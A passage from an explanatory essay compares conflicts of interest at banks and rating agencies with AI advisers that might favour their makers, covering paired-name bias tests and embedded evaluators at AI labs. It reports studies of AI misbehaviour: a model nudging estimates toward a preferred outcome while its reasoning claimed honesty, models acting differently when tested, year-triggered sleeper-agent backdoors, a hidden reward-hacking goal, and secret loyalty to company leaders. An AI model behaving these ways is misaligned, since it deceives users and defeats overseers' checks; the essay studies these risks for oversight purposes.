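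OpenAI also says that it uses one system to write replies and another to find and nominate suitable ads (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). The ad system includes a language model that reads the conversation. This separation resembles the firewall between bankers and analysts, and it should keep a particular advertiser's payment from influencing a particular answer. But a chatbot company could still prefer whichever version of its model kept more people shopping, much as S&P's managers had market share in mind when they updated their CDO model. None of the studies above tested whether ChatGPT's answers have changed since the ads arrived.

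In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. These agents favor the seller openly, because the user has chosen to talk to the seller's representative. They are also the closest real counterpart to Wu and colleagues' booking assistant, so that study's results on undisclosed prices, flattering descriptions and harmful products matter most for products like these.

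### Could anyone spot a hidden lean?

None of these studies reported a model that its maker had deliberately and secretly biased, but their tests could not have identified one. If Anthropic had trained Claude to favour the company, Claude's answers about jobs and bubbles might look the same as they do now. Studies of the returns on stock analysts' recommendations could not identify deliberate bias either.

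Reading the model's reasoning does not settle the matter either. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user told the models that money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one run, the good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. The model first estimated 54 million, then lowered its assumption about spots per giraffe from 450 to 300, which brought the total to 36 million. In its reasoning, it wrote that it was giving its honest answer regardless of the bet.

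Each assumption was plausible, and together they led to the preferred result, much as small changes to a correlation or recovery rate could raise a CDO tranche's rating to AAA. About 90% of Claude Opus 4.6's estimates favored the good cause, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6 and an expected 50% for an unbiased model. This test involved a moral stake rather than a commercial one, and Claude was probably not hiding a plan, but its written reasoning would have reassured a reader who took it at face value. In finance, the best evidence of motive came from internal emails and from what S&P and Moody's admitted in their settlements. For an AI company, the equivalent would be its training data and the instructions it gave to the people who graded the model's answers, which outsiders rarely see.

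## Which tests and safeguards from finance carry over to AI advisers?

Michaely and Womack had to compare different companies and argue about whether they were alike, because they could not have one analyst rate the same company both as a client of the bank and as a non-client. With an AI adviser, a tester can change only the company's name, as Betley and colleagues did, and get the answers the same day. This makes comparing clients with non-clients easier and more precise than it was in finance. The other tests carry over less well.

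| What researchers compared in finance | What a tester can compare for an AI adviser | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank's recommendations of clients and non-clients | Answers to one question about the adviser's maker and about a rival | The two companies may really differ |
| The AAA share granted and the share the agency's model allowed | The adviser's recommendation and the result of its own stated criteria | The criteria or scores may lean too |
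| Recommendations and later returns | Forecasts about the maker and its rivals, and what happened | Most advice has no recorded outcome |
| How long analysts took to downgrade clients and others | How often the adviser mentions the same bad news about its maker and a rival | Models learn of real events at different times |

### One question, two names

Suppose a tester writes 2,000 questions about whether to buy a product, take a job or make an investment, and asks an AI adviser each one twice. One version names the adviser's maker and the other names a rival, but the wording is otherwise identical. In 1,840 pairs the adviser gives the same verdict both times. In 100 pairs it is favourable only when the question names the maker, and in 60 only when the question names the rival.

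net lean = (100 − 60) ÷ 2,000 = 2 percentage points

If the name made no difference, each of the 160 changed answers would be equally likely to go either way. The gap between the two counts would then have a standard error of √160, or about 12.6 pairs (0.63 percentage points). The actual gap of 40 pairs is about 3.2 standard errors from zero. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 500 such tests.

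Yet a critic who read all 4,000 answers might find nothing wrong with any of them, because the 160 questions whose answers changed were close enough for a competent adviser to decide either way. Since 60 answers changed in the rival's favour, about 60 of the 100 that changed in the maker's favour would probably have changed anyway. The lean produced the other 40 or so, but nobody can tell which ones. At the same rate, an adviser answering ten million such questions about its maker would give 200,000 more favourable answers than it would about the rival.

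Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers would differ even if the question stayed the same. These differences cancel out on average but make the estimate less precise. The 2,000 pairs also need to be reasonably independent. If they were 100 questions worded 20 ways each, and the results for different wordings had a correlation of 0.3, each group of 20 would give about as much information as three independent pairs. The same 2-point lean would then be only 1.2 standard errors from zero.

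An adviser may also favour its maker because the maker is the better company. Giving the rival's adviser the same pairs to compare helps to separate merit from bias. If company A's adviser favours A over B by 5 points, and B's adviser favours A by 3, the 3 points they agree on may reflect A's merits. The 2-point gap depends on who made the adviser, but it does not show which adviser is biased.

### Criteria, forecasts and bad news

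OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules against favouring themselves, so a tester can compare answers with those rules, as Griffin and Tang did with published standards for CDOs. But a rule against giving the maker special weight leaves much more to judgment than Fitch's numerical AAA standard of 0.08%. Dubash and Friedler instead used performance tests as an external standard.

A tester can also ask the adviser to weight the criteria and score the products, then check whether its recommendation matches its own scores. Suppose it gives price a weight of 50%, reliability 30% and ease of use 20%, and scores a rival's product 8, 7 and 6 out of ten and its maker's product 6, 8 and 8. The weighted totals are 7.3 for the rival and 7.0 for the maker. If the adviser recommends its maker's product anyway, it is acting like a rating committee that granted more AAA than its model allowed. One such departure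 is defensible, since scores leave things out, but honest departures should not keep favouring the maker over many comparisons. This test misses any bias in the scores themselves, just as Griffin and Tang's adjustment missed generous assumptions about correlation.

A stock analyst's recommendation can be checked against the share's later return. The closest equivalent for an AI adviser is to check its forecasts against what happens. Suppose an adviser gives an average probability of 70% to 200 product launches and sales targets at its maker, and 60% of them happen. It gives an average of 65% to 200 at rival companies, and 63% happen. It has overrated its maker by 10 points and the rivals by 2. Even if all the outcomes are independent, the 8-point difference is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero. The tester may have to wait a year for this weak result, and by then the maker will probably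 have replaced the model. Much advice can't be tested this way because the outcome of the rejected option is never known. For example, someone who takes one job never learns how the other would have gone.

O'Brien, McNichols and Lin measured how long analysts took to respond to bad news. A slow response from an AI adviser is harder to interpret, because a model without web access has no information about events after its training data end. It is easier to test whether the adviser leaves out bad news. A tester can give it a report of a security breach, change only the company's name, and count how often it mentions the breach to a potential customer. Wu and colleagues found similar omissions in their tests with sponsors. Qwen 3 Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, left out prices in 24% of comparisons where they would have hurt the sponsor.

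### What is harder with AI

The analysts whom Michaely and Womack studied did not know that anyone would compare their recommendations. An AI model, however, may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found this in joint work with OpenAI, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Two thousand similar questions about one company look like a test, but testers can reduce the problem by taking questions from real users, changing only the names, and spreading them over many accounts.

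A bias may also appear only in rare cases. Suppose an adviser sides with its maker only on one question in 1,000, such as those that mention a particular lawsuit, but does so every time. A random set of 2,000 questions would contain two of these on average, and about one set in seven would contain none. The average lean would be 0.1 percentage points, far too small to notice with a standard error of 0.63. If answers varied as much as those in the example, the tester would need about 320,000 pairs for a lean of 0.1 points to be two standard errors from zero. The tester would need fewer questions by guessing where the maker has most at stake and asking more there, but the guess may be wrong.

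Any test result applies only to the version tested. A company can replace a model within months and change its instructions overnight, so testers have to repeat their tests with every release.

Changing the company's name in a question won't reveal a leaning that rival companies' models share, such as the enthusiasm for AI that Trabelsi and colleagues found in all 11 of their models. A tester could instead ask a model whether the same licensing rule is reasonable for AI companies, drug makers and airlines. But these industries carry different risks, so different answers could be sensible. Testers could also compare the model's answers with those of human experts, though many of those experts also have a stake in AI.

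### Looking for a hidden loyalty

A rare bias could be deliberate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a company's leaders could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, and that these systems could pass that loyalty on to models they help build. Their concern is political power, but a company could use the same method to promote its products.

Experiments show that a model can have a hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed the flaws, and the standard training that companies use to make models safe did not reliably remove the behaviour.

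In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in training, and asked four teams to work out what was odd about it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. This was one exercise with one model, so it is limited evidence about how much access investigators need. But it fits the experience in finance, where the best evidence about motives came from inside the companies.

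### Can a model hold an honest opinion?

Under American fraud law, courts consider whether an expert believed the published opinion. It is unclear whether a language model believes anything, but testers can still look for the kind of contradiction that helped the Corvis investors in court. Those investors got further than the others because they alleged that the analyst had told colleagues one thing and the public another. A tester can have a model compare two products with the brands hidden, then again with the brands shown. If the model prefers its developer's product only when the brands are shown, the brand changed the verdict. This doesn't prove bias, because a brand can provide real information about repairs or customer service.

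It makes more sense to apply the honest-belief standard to the people at the company. As in the Justice Department's suit against S&P, a case could rest on the company's promises, such as OpenAI's promise that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, instead of on any particular answer. If a company promised unbiased answers while its own tests showed bias, it would be saying something its staff knew to be false. If it had never run the tests, a plaintiff could borrow from *Omnicare* and argue that the promise misled people because the company hid how little basis it had for making it. The company could reply that *Omnicare* was about securities documents, or that its promise was puffery, as S&P argued without success.

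### Firewalls, published results and disclosure

The best evidence for separating commercial staff from the experts is the 2003 settlement, after which favouritism toward clients fell by as much as 81% at the banks it covered. An AI company could keep people who sell advertising or subscriptions away from the training data and the instructions for people who grade answers. It could also keep them out of decisions about which version to release, to avoid delays like S&P's with its new CDO model.

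A firewall cannot remove a bias that the model learned from ordinary text. It also does little about staff who own shares in their employer, as many AI researchers do, and so gain when its products sell. Moody's agreed to stop basing some employees' pay on the company's results, but a similar rule would be a much bigger change for an AI company that pays its researchers partly in shares.

Publishing results may do more. When banks had to publish the percentage of their stock recommendations that were "buys", it fell quickly, although there were other pressures too. An AI company could publish the net lean of each new model on a set of paired questions. If the questions were also public, the company could train the model to pass them, just as bankers designed tranches that barely met the AAA test. So an outside body would have to write the questions, keep them secret and replace them regularly.

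In the coin-jar experiments, advisers who disclosed a conflict exaggerated more. A chatbot may not react as the students did, but testers can check by running the same pairs with and without a disclosure. A warning is also more useful if it includes a number, as in "This adviser ranks its maker's products 0.2 places too high on average" rather than "This adviser may favour its maker". That figure is an average over many rankings, so the ranking a user receives may be right or a whole place out.

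### Who chooses and pays the reviewers?

Outside reviewers have begun to work inside the AI companies. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply "embedded" evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist. Accenture is also the largest business user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

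This is close to issuer-pays, because the company under review chooses and pays the reviewer. The reviewer also has other business with the company, as the banks had with the companies their analysts covered. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter published the same day and signed by more than 100 people, says evaluators should have no significant other business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fall short of the first condition. The letter also says each company should use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder to shop for a favourable one.

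The companies and evaluators also argued over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had agreed. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies had sought significant control, out of concern for trade secrets. One proposal would have stopped evaluators from working inside two companies at once. This would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on one client and prevent the same people from comparing two companies.

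Two days after that report, Anthropic gave employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include that they should hold no shares in the company they evaluate (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require some redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

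In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other AI developers. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgment on points where competent experts could differ. They do at least know that evidence is missing, whereas before 2010 investors usually never heard about a rating that an issuer had turned down.

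OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors, whom it names in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, differ from both issuer-pays and the Accenture deal:

| | Credit ratings before 2010 | Accenture at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The issuer or its bank | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
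| Who pays | The issuer, usually only if the agency issued the rating | Anthropic | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| What the public sees | Only ratings the issuer accepts | No common reporting standard yet | Transluce's report, after any redactions, on released models only |
| What may come next | More deals | Work over five years | A fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |

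Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* commits Transluce to reporting which requests for access OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's terms do not let OpenAI redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

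Evaluators who take no fee can still have other incentives to be lenient. Transluce will document its working conditions using the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that this standard overlooks pending job offers, lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and cannot stop an evaluator from going easy on a company to be invited back. The rating agencies had similar problems with analysts who hoped to work for an issuer. White thought that having thousands of issuers helped keep the agencies honest. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, so the hope of being invited back may matter more for AI evaluators.

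In other ways, AI evaluators face less pressure to be lenient than rating agencies do. Regulators don't write evaluators' reports into their rules as they have with credit ratings, and a slightly more favorable report doesn't lower a company's interest costs. The reviews mostly cover dangers such as sabotage and deception, not whether a chatbot recommends its maker's products. But anyone who can use the chatbot can test that by changing the names in a question and seeing whether the advice changes, whereas buyers of CDOs had no similar way to check a AAA rating.

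Six companies that signed a White House accord on AI, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Even when audits are required, AI companies that pick their own auditors could look for lenient ones. Before 2008, sellers of bonds needed ratings to reach many banks and insurers, but they still chose the agency.
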